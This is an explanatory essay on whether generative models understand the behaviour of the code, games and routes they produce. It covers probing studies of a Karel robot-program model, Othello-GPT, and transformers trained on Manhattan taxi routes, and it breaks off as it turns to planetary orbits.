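# Do models that generate code, games and molecules understand how those things behave?

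## What it would mean for a generator to understand behaviour

A generative model is a computer program, usually a large neural network, that produces new text, images, code or other data after training on many examples. Large language models write software and invent rules for games, and related models propose three-dimensional structures for proteins. These outputs are artifacts, meaning things that people go on to use. A programmer runs the code, players play the game, and a laboratory tests the protein. The dynamics of a system are the way its state changes over time, and for an artifact they include whatever it does in use. A generator is a model used to produce artifacts. Whether it can predict how its artifacts will behave is a separate question from whether it can produce them.

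A short Python function shows why. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, took it from ChatGPT's answers to HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 programming problems. The problem asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Slightly shortened, ChatGPT's answer runs:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
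    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

This code looks fine and passes HumanEval's own tests. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it correctly returns [2, 3]. But given [6, 8, 1] for both lists, it returns [8, 1, 6], which is out of order. The last line causes the error by turning the sorted list back into a set, because Python sets do not preserve order. The standard interpreter keeps a small set in a table of eight slots and puts each whole number in the slot that matches its remainder after division by eight, if that slot is free. So 8 goes in slot 0, ahead of 1 and 6. When the shared numbers all lie between 0 and 7, the output happens to be sorted.

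Writing this function, predicting that it returns [8, 1, 6], and judging whether it meets the request are three separate abilities. Someone who remembers that sets have no order can tell that the function is wrong without being able to predict its output, while someone who simulates the interpreter can work out the output without noticing that it breaks the request. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024), a study of how code models handle incorrect programs, therefore uses separate prompts for whether the code is correct and what it outputs. The output prompt tells the model to answer for the code as written, even if the code is wrong.

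Human programmers also overlook inputs. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a fault in the binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in a well-known textbook. One line adds two positions in a list before halving the sum, and in a list of about a billion elements the sum can overflow and become negative. The fault went unnoticed for two decades, and Bloch's own version in the Java library contained it too. Overlooking a single input is therefore weak evidence that a person or a model doesn't understand a program.

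### What training rewards

Given a request r, a generator samples an artifact a from a probability distribution P(a | r), which gives the probability of each possible artifact for that request. The artifact's behaviour is a function f(a, x), where x stands for the conditions of use, such as the input to a program, the other cards and the opponent's moves in a game, or the molecules surrounding a protein. Predicting means computing f(a, x) for a particular x. Judging means deciding whether f(a, x) satisfies r for every x that the request covers. One x for which the artifact fails is enough to reject it, but accepting it requires some reason to think that there is no such x. A verifier is whatever does the judging, which may be the generator itself, another model, a test suite, a simulator or an experiment.

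Language models learn P by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the model assigns a probability to each token given everything before it:

P(a | r) = P(a₁ | r) × P(a₂ | r, a₁) × P(a₃ | r, a₁, a₂) × …

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the example texts more probable. The function f is not part of this objective. It affects training only through the data, because people mostly keep programs that work, and tutorials and bug reports show outputs next to the code that produced them.

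Researchers disagree about how far this indirect influence goes. Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026), in *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, argue that models of this kind treat code purely as text and don't inherently understand how it executes. But *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that predicting what follows an action is a case of predicting the next tokens from the previous ones, so sufficiently diverse data may teach a model dynamics implicitly. Neither position follows from the training objective alone, because it specifies what the network should output but not how the network should compute it.

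Developers can also put f into the training signal deliberately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict the next observation from an environment, such as the response to a terminal command. Reinforcement learning on programming problems, where a test suite scores the model's code, also brings in f, but only at the inputs the tests cover.

### Looking inside the network

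As a network processes its input, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. To find out what these contain, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. Belinkov (2021) reviews the difficulties with this method in *Probing Classifiers*. A probe can extract a good deal even from a network with random weights, and a flexible probe can memorise its own training examples. One remedy is to retrain the probe on randomised labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtract that score from the original.

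Often the property of interest is the state of some system, meaning everything about it at one moment that determines what can happen next. A world model is a representation, inside the network or written out, from which one can predict a system's next states. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) separates two uses of the term, one that stresses interpreting the present situation and one that stresses predicting how the world will change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a testable definition closer to the first. Let s be the true state of the world, m(s) a simplified description of it, and h the network's hidden state. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, typically a linear one, gives g(h) = m(s), at least approximately.

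That condition is too easy to meet, so they add others. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute m(s) directly from the input. It counts as emergent only if no such function can compute m(s) from the output, since a network trained to output the sentiment of a text will represent sentiment somewhere. It is causal if altering it changes the output as expected. Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When the researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network produced negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network produced positive text. But the definition deliberately leaves out the effects of actions, so a network could satisfy every condition and still be unable to compute what happens next.

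### Five tests

The simplest test is to supply a and x and ask the model to predict f(a, x). Correct answers on many new inputs are strong evidence that something in the model approximates f over that range, but they do not show what that something is. As Li and colleagues point out, a lookup table could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from the moves so far, but it would be unhelpful to call the table a model of the game. A model could also ignore the code of `common` and answer from the request, in which case it would be right on all of HumanEval's inputs and wrong on [6, 8, 1]. Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because one slip in a long calculation can spoil an otherwise sound prediction.

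One test of understanding is whether a model can tell correct artifacts from faulty ones. A good score means more when the faulty artifacts look right, because a model can reject clumsy ones on style alone. A generator's own mistakes are a ready source of faulty artifacts that look right. A model may score low because it doesn't understand how the artifacts behave, but also because it tends to approve everything or misreads the request. The difference between this score and the rate at which the model produces correct artifacts is called the generation-verification gap, and the Generative AI Paradox is a hypothesis about it.

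If the 8 in [6, 8, 1] becomes a 7 in both lists, the function returns [1, 6, 7], correctly sorted. A counterfactual test makes a change like this, which must alter the right answer, and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. de Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, base their whole method of assessing people's understanding of technology on such what-if questions. Passing shows that the answer depends on what was changed, which the original correct answer could not show by itself. If the answer stays the same when the code has changed, the earlier success probably came from familiarity. However, an altered input is often also less familiar, so a failure should be interpreted with caution. Edits that should not change the answer are a useful control.

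A transfer test gives the same system a different task. One might ask a model that predicts the outputs of `common` well to repair the function or find an input that breaks it. If a single representation of the function's behaviour serves all these tasks, skill at one should carry over to the others. Success suggests that the model has such a representation, unless the training data covered each task separately. Failure suggests that the knowledge is tied to the format of the original task, but it is not conclusive, because the new task has demands of its own. For example, finding a breaking input requires a search, and people who know that sets are unordered can still take a while to think of trying the number 8.

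The remaining test uses probes to check whether the network represents the system's state internally. A high score, after controls, shows that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that this information may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in the output. Stronger experiments therefore overwrite the hidden state to test whether the output changes. A low score means either that the information is absent or that the probe was too weak to find it. The test also requires access to a network's internals, which outside researchers rarely have for the leading commercial models.

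### Three views of understanding

Even with a complete set of results, people could still disagree about whether a generator understands behaviour, because there is no settled account of what understanding is. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form, that is, on strings alone, cannot learn meaning, because meaning relates strings to something outside them, such as what a speaker intends. They applied the same argument to code, saying that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, would have nothing in its training data from which to learn how to execute one.

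The argument depends on whether real training data consist of form alone. Programs often contain assertions, statements that an expression has a certain value, and these give some information about meaning. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) proves that assertions suffice for languages with a strong form of semantic transparency (roughly, those in which an expression means the same thing wherever it occurs), but that the task can become uncomputable for other languages. This limits what a learner can achieve in general, though it could still learn a useful approximation. The argument is also weaker for models trained on execution results. A program's meaning can also be defined precisely, which makes the claim easier to test. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and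 Rinard, 2024) defines it as the program's execution traces, the sequences of states it passes through on each input, and uses this definition to test the claim on a small model that writes programs for a simulated robot.

A more practical school equates understanding with reliable prediction and control. In *Do Machines Understand?*, Thórisson and Kremelberg (2017) propose four measurable abilities: to predict a phenomenon, to achieve goals with respect to it, to explain it, and to create or re-create it. By this standard, a generator's ability to produce artifacts is some evidence of understanding, but they also deny that performing a task proves understanding of it. Keyon Vafa, a researcher quoted in Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, looks for a world model stable enough to support reasoning in unfamiliar conditions.

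The standard objection comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Thórisson and Kremelberg answer such cases by arguing that explicit rules for everything people might write about would outnumber the atoms in the universe, so a real system with that range has to generalise. This seems right for broad abilities, but it is much less reassuring about a narrow benchmark, which a system might pass by memorising a few thousand cases.

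Those who take Blockhead seriously conclude that understanding requires the right internal mechanism. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding: internal features that work like concepts, representations that track facts and changes in the world, and compact circuits that capture a principle behind many facts. The paper also stresses that crude heuristics persist alongside the deeper mechanisms in the same model. So a model might answer one question about a program by tracking the program's state and the next by using a shortcut. A probe that finds the state does not show which method produced a given answer.

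Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, doubt that tracking states is enough for understanding. They use Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment of a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When it tests 641, a certain domino never falls. Tracking every domino would show that its neighbours never fell either, but the explanation is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi object to counting primality as one of the world model's states, because a framework that admits any abstract concept as a state explains less and is harder to refute. The function `common` is a somewhat similar case. A full trace ends in [8, 1, 6], but the general fact that sets are unordered explains the failure and predicts others like it. Beckmann and Queloz's third level is meant to capture knowledge of general facts like this one.

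Prediction and control seem to matter most to someone deciding whether to use an artifact. The mechanism also matters, as evidence of how the artifact would behave on inputs nobody has tried.

### A model alone and a model with tools

Current coding agents do not have to predict what `common` returns, because they can run it. With an interpreter, a model can obtain f(a, x) exactly for any x it submits. Whether this counts as understanding depends on whether one treats the interpreter as part of the system. De Jong and De Haro call an artifact intelligible to someone who can recognise the characteristic consequences of its operation without operating it. By that standard, a correct output from the interpreter is not evidence that the model understands the code. Someone who only wants working software may reasonably assess the model and the interpreter together.

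In an intermediate case, a model can write out the program's state line by line before it answers, so that it can read part of the state from the text instead of tracking it all in its hidden states. A model that fails when it must answer immediately may succeed this way, so scores with and without the written steps measure different things.

An agent that can run the code still has to choose x. If it tried `common` only on HumanEval's inputs, it would become more confident in a faulty function. Liu and colleagues exposed faults of this kind by generating far more inputs, raising the average from fewer than 10 tests per problem to 764. The measured success rates of the models they examined, all from 2023 or earlier, fell by as much as 28.9%. Not every kind of artifact comes with an interpreter, either. A game engine can apply the rules of a game exactly, but someone has to supply the players'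 decisions. For a protein, simulators only approximate f, and laboratory experiments are needed to settle how it behaves.

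## A small model that writes robot programs and tracks their execution

If a program's meaning is its set of execution traces, researchers can test whether a network that writes programs also represents what those programs do at each step. Jin and Rinard tested this on a model small enough to train from scratch, using training text that never shows the intermediate steps. The model writes programs in a reduced version of Karel, a language Stanford uses in its introductory programming course. The programs control a robot on an 8-by-8 grid that contains obstacles and markers. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle blocks it, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` rotate it in place, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square. Jin and Rinard left out Karel's loops and conditions, so each command runs exactly once, in the order written.

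For each training example, the researchers generated a random program of 6 to 10 commands and ran it on five random grids. The example listed each starting grid with its final grid, followed by the program. They trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with 350 million parameters on 500,000 of these examples, purely to predict the next token. After training, they gave the model 10,000 test cases, each with five new pairs of grids, and 92.4% of the programs it wrote turned all five starting grids into their final grids. Each program was checked only on those five grids, so it could pass and still fail on a sixth.

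Accuracy rose unevenly. During the first half of training, which Jin and Rinard call babbling, it stayed around 10% and the programs were repetitive. At one point the model produced nine `pickMarker` commands for every request. Over the next quarter, which they call syntax acquisition, the programs became far more varied but accuracy reached only 25%. In the last quarter, which they call semantics acquisition, the programs' variety hardly changed while accuracy climbed above 90%. These names are interpretations of the curves, and finding out whether the model was developing anything like semantics requires examining its hidden states.

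### What the probe has to recover

Suppose the robot starts out facing east on a grid whose only obstacle is two squares to the east. A six-command program then produces this trace:

| Command | Position relative to start | Facing | Obstacle directly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | east | no |
| `move` | 1 east | east | yes |
| `turnRight` | 1 east | south | no |
| `move` | 1 east, 1 south | south | no |
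| `putMarker` | 1 east, 1 south | south | no |
| `turnLeft` | 1 east, 1 south | east | no |
| `move` | 2 east, 1 south | east | no |

The training text would contain only the grids for the top and bottom rows. Jin and Rinard recorded the network's hidden states as it wrote programs, averaged them across layers, and trained probes to predict the three properties in the table. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe. For probes that were small neural networks with one and two layers, it was 79.1% and 82.3%, respectively.

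The task is slightly harder than it looks because each hidden state comes from the moment when the model is choosing a command, but the probe has to give the robot's state after that command. The two-layer probe scored 85.6% for the state one command earlier.

During the second half of training, probe accuracy and the share of correct programs rose together. A linear fit between them explains 90.4% of the variation with the linear probe, 88.6% with the one-layer probe and 82.1% with the two-layer probe. This correlation suggests that tracking the robot helps the model write correct programs, but it can't establish that, because many things improve together as a network trains.

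The model might also have memorised states from its training data. Jin and Rinard could test this because every training program had at least six commands, so the model never saw a grid labelled as the result of a shorter program. The two-layer probe identified the robot's direction 87.1% of the time after five commands and 87.6% after six, so accuracy barely rose at the point where memorisation could begin to help. The linear probe's accuracy rose more, from 51.5% to 59.9%, which suggests that the model recalls some states as well as tracking them. Accuracy on position fell from 93.3% after one command to 62.9% after eight. Accumulating errors could explain this drop, but position is also easier to guess when the robot has had little chance to move.

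### States the program has not reached

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict where the robot would be one and two commands later, before the model had written those commands. The two-layer probe scored 79.2% for one command ahead and 77.3% for two. A baseline that assumes the robot will stay in its true current state scored 83.9% and 75.6%.

This baseline is hard to beat. It starts from perfect knowledge of the present, while the probe scores only 82.3% on it. Assuming no change is also often right, because the marker commands affect none of the three properties and a turn never affects position. So the probe can lose to the baseline one step ahead and still pick up real information about the future. Its score also declines more slowly, by 5 points over two steps against 24.4 for the baseline. But only the two-layer probe ever overtakes the baseline, and by just 1.7 points. Jin and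 Rinard conclude that the network encodes what it intends to write.

Some of that ability to predict future states probably comes from the prompt, since the final grids show where the robot has to end up. Jin and Rinard also ran a test in which they replaced the final grids with empty ones and made the model follow the original random program. The two-layer probe still scored 82.5% on the previous state, so the network could follow commands it had already processed without being given the destination. The score for one step ahead dropped to 56.7%, which is unsurprising because nothing in the prompt now indicated which command would come next.

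### Does the probe do the work?

A two-layer probe can do some calculation itself. The hidden states might contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe might learn to execute that list because it is trained on the correct intermediate states. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. To test it, they kept the programs and hidden states the same but changed what the commands mean, recomputed every trace, and trained new probes to predict the new states. If the hypothesis were right, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones.

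One alteration swaps left and right turns. In the example above, the robot would then finish one square north of its starting row instead of one square south. The other alteration reassigns all five commands: `move` becomes a left turn, `turnRight` becomes a step forward, `turnLeft` becomes a right turn, and `pickMarker` and `putMarker` become right and left turns. The example program would now leave the robot one square north of its start, facing south. The probes' scores on the current state were:

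| Probe | Original meanings | Turns swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every score fell, and fell more when the new meanings were further from the original ones. Jin and Rinard therefore reject the syntactic record hypothesis. The small drops in the middle column fit their account, because swapping the turns mostly produces a mirror image of the original path, which a probe could work out from a representation of the original.

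However, the tasks in the outer columns differ in difficulty. Under the original meanings, two commands in five turn the robot. After the full reassignment, four in five do, so its direction would be harder to follow from any kind of record. Swapping the turns avoids this problem, but the two-layer probe then lost only 1.7 points. The final grids may account for part of even that difference, because they show the results of the original meanings, which helps the original probe. When Jin and Rinard blanked out the grids, the effect of swapping the turns shrank, for the previous state, to 0.7 points with the linear probe and 0.1 with the two-layer probe. The control does make it unlikely that a bare list of commands explains all the results, but it is less clear how much of the 82.3% comes from the network itself.

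MIT News quoted Rinard as saying that the language model develops an internal model of the simulated reality. The experiment does not show whether the network uses this internal model when it generates commands, because Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands but not the hidden states.

### Changing the board inside an Othello model

An earlier experiment on the board game Othello did alter the hidden states. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training text listed only the squares played, such as C4 and D3, without the board or the rules.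 The next move that the model ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without games that begin with C5, one of the four possible openings, still erred only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues looked for the board in the network's hidden states by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network, while two-layer probes reduced the error to 1.7%. The researchers then adjusted the hidden states until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, let the network finish its calculation, and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and wrongly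 included moves, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network must therefore use something very close to the information the probe detects.

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy. To convert "mine" into "black", a probe has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could change the model's moves by adding a vector to its hidden states, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

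A probe's score also means little until one knows how much of it is available without the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this with a floor, the accuracy achievable from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the accuracy achievable from everything in the input. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello, a probe could in principle score 100%, because the moves determine the board. As a baseline, Garg used only a record of who had played on each square and when, ignoring every flip, and got about 80%. His linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, which is below the baseline and so is no evidence that the network calculates flips. With the relabelled discs, a linear probe scored 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and 100%. This strongly supports the claim that Othello-GPT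 represents the board. Raw scores can mislead without a baseline, since 75% accuracy over three categories sounds respectable.

Other networks give similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, learned the board layout when trained on Othello moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on a one-layer Othello-GPT, which has very little room to replay a game move by move.

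### A board assembled from local rules

How a transformer works out the state of the board is puzzling. A person would update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't use its finished result for one move as the starting point for the next. Updating the board move by move through a full game would take about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight.

OthelloGPT seems to rely largely on a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is right if the move trapped discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the neuron's response doesn't depend on who owned those discs, so it must sometimes be wrong, leaving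 other parts of the network to correct the result.

To see how common such rules are, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity from the board with a short decision tree of at most four yes-or-no questions. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of the later layers. They then switched off the neurons whose rules matched one particular line of discs. For squares outside the central 4-by-4 block, the probability of the matching move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different line did. The rules clearly affect the output, but switching them off usually didn't eliminate the move, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

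These results are evidence against the network using a single compact procedure to play out a game, but they don't show that it uses only unrelated tricks. Singh and colleagues note that Maar (2025) found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't fit the local rules. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) also argues that using a separate probe for each square misses structure the squares share. Local rules aren't necessarily fragile, either. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines that run through its square, so rules about lines can work on boards that no game would reach. This may be why the interventions on impossible boards succeeded.

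The network also relies on more than its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often arrives at the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board becomes readable. They suspect a shortcut, since each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves in these late positions, so it appears to use both methods at once.

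A model that tracks the board accurately may still not follow the rules perfectly. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the model's single preferred move. Training data also matters. The version that Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 championship games, instead of 20 million random ones, preferred an illegal move 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues recount that this version can also treat the same board differently depending on the opening that led to it.

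### From straight-line programs to real code

The Karel experiment bears most directly on whether next-token prediction can ever produce a representation of what programs do. Its training text contained more than form in Bender and Koller's sense, because the final grids are the results of running programs. Bender and Koller had allowed that a system might learn meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard did not equip their model to do this, yet it learned to encode at least part of the robot's state. Although Karel is a toy language, this one example is enough to refute the claim that next-token prediction can never produce such a representation.

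It is much weaker evidence about ordinary software, because straight-line programs are unusually easy to track. The robot's direction depends only on its starting direction and the number of right turns minus the number of left turns. Its position is harder to track because obstacles can block a move, but the commands still run in the order they are written, and ten commands produce ten states. A loop could run one line many times, so a few tokens could stand for hundreds of states. With a condition, the five grids could follow different paths through the same program, and a point in the text would no longer correspond to one point in the execution.

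Probes become harder to interpret in richer languages as well. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), a transformer learned to work out the values of variables in short programs, yet the best linear probe recovered only 30.87% of those values and 8.90% of complete program states. When the researchers copied hidden states from one run into another, the answers changed in ways that showed how the network passes each value along. The information was spread over several positions, but the probe read only one at a time. A low probe score is therefore poor evidence that a network does not track a program.

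High scores on real code can mislead in the opposite direction. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes using probes to read the final value of a variable from four code models, on Python programs that the researchers had run. The probes easily beat guessing from the whole vocabulary, but none was reliably better than guessing among the values visible in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time.

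Evidence from current coding agents is more encouraging, but it concerns properties of whole programs rather than each step of their execution. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that hidden states in two such models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, encode properties of the program the model is editing, most strongly in the middle layers. Correctness, which other researchers look for in large code models, is also a property of the whole program. The Karel probes tested for a record of what each variable holds after each line, and a network can encode whole-program properties without one.

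## Models that generate taxi routes and planetary orbits

Besides probing a network for a system's state, researchers can test for it from outside by checking whether the network's outputs are consistent with a single world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with transformers that generate taxi routes through Manhattan. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the models were not given this map. Each training example contained only an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as N or SW. One model learned from shortest routes, another from random walks, and a third from "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic.

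All three did well on the usual measures. The turn they ranked most likely was legal almost 100% of the time, and between 96% and 99% of the routes they generated for new pairs of intersections were valid from start to finish. The model trained on shortest routes generated the shortest possible route 97% of the time. Linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy.

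The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The share of routes that were still valid depended heavily on the training data:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
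| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so the first model had no examples of recovering from one, whereas random walks contain many such examples.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They kept the true intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't otherwise be followed. Even for the model trained on random walks, the result looked little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled northwest ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers. As a control, the researchers inserted random wrong directions into correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random slips. But the control can't rule out the possibility that the model has a good map and sometimes mistakes its location on it.

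### Testing for states without looking inside

A street map is a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a limited number of states in which the current state and the next symbol determine the new state. For the taxi, the state is its current intersection together with its destination, and the symbols are directions. If the automaton has no redundant states, the Myhill-Nerode theorem from the 1950s implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. One can therefore test whether a model tracks states by comparing the continuations it accepts after different histories.

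Suppose a town has four intersections, A, B, C and D, in a row from west to east along a two-way street. A taxi starts at A, and we can ignore its destination. Only east (E) is legal at A and only west (W) at D, but both are legal at B and C, so the next turn alone can't distinguish B from C. A sequence of two turns can, because the taxi can go E E from B and reach D, but from C the second E would run off the end of the street.

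Vafa and colleagues' compression metric compares histories that reach the same state. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The histories E and E E W both end at B, so a model should accept the same continuations after each. Accepting E E after E but not after E E W would be a disagreement. The metric is strict, since a pair of histories scores 0 if the test finds any disagreement and 1 only if it finds none.

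The distinction metric compares histories that reach different states. E ends at B and E E ends at C, so the model should accept the continuation E E after the first history and reject it after the second. The true boundary between two states is the set of continuations that are legal from one but not the other, leaving out any that merely extend a shorter one in the set. The model's boundary is the same thing with "accepted by the model" in place of "legal". The metric has two parts:

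recall = share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second

precision = share of the model's boundary that is really legal from the first state and illegal from the second

A model that accepted every sequence of E and W would never suggest an illegal next turn at B or C. It would also have perfect compression, because it would treat all histories alike. But its recall for B and C would be zero, so both metrics are needed.

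| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly but treats matching histories alike only half the time. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in the language models of the time, using puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21. Given two equivalent sets of clues, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

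### An accurate map and a lost taxi

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the hidden states of the random-walk model. They averaged the hidden states recorded at each intersection to get a characteristic direction for it, then used these directions to infer the taxi's position. For 99.6% of intersections, the inferred position was correct at least 90% of the time. Separate probes predicted which intersection a given turn would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training.

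The model also uses this map. In one experiment, the researchers waited until a taxi was one move from its goal, then edited the model's hidden states to place the taxi at a different intersection, also one move from the goal. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that would have been right from the false position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so only 8% of the time when the edit used a random intersection.

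Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to the model losing track of the taxi's position. The model represents thousands of intersections as directions in a small part of its hidden state, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the model can confuse that position with another. The signal is particularly weak when a taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the test used to draw the map.

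This changes the meaning of the compression score. In all 146 pairs of histories that the researchers inspected, the hidden states encoded the correct shared intersection, although 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. The model had represented both histories as leading to the same place, and its errors came later, when it continued the routes. But when the researchers continually strengthened the signal for the true position, the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so either the fix was incomplete or the model has other problems too.

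For the two models trained on shortest routes, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in the hidden states, so Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion seems right for those two. Architecture also affects performance on the taxi task. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from adding layers and almost none from making each layer wider.

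### Learning a new task from a few examples

People often fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test around this. Many different rules can fit a small dataset, and a model's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some rules over others. If pretraining has taught a model to track a system's state, it should favour rules that depend on the state. Their inductive bias probe works as follows, using the four-intersection street as an example:

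1. Choose a world model that assigns a state to every input. Here the input is a history of turns and the state is the taxi's intersection.
2. Give each state a random label of 0 or 1, and label a sample of 100 histories accordingly.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on the sample and record its predictions for new histories.
4. Repeat this with new labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

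If B has the label 1 and the sample includes the history E, a model that generalises by position should also predict 1 for E E W. Writing m(x) for a fine-tuned copy's prediction on input x, the two scores are:

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′)), for inputs x and x′ in the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)), for inputs in different states

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They tested a street almost identical to this one, with two to five positions and the extra option of staying put. With five positions, every pretrained model's preferred move was legal 100% of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, pretraining did not improve the transformer's score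 for respecting state.

The models tended to group states that have the same legal next moves, as B and C do. This does not prove that they lack a map, because Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the random-walk taxi model, which could still distinguish the intersections. The grouping even helped, since a model that confuses two intersections with the same exits will still choose a legal turn.

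Predicting random labels is also an unusual task for a game like Othello. Two boards that differ by one disc can have unrelated labels, so a detailed representation of the squares helps little unless the model can recognise the whole board. Pretraining had clearly taught the transformer something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without pretraining.

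### Orbits without gravity

The researchers' best-known experiment concerns planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions of where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and cannonballs:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

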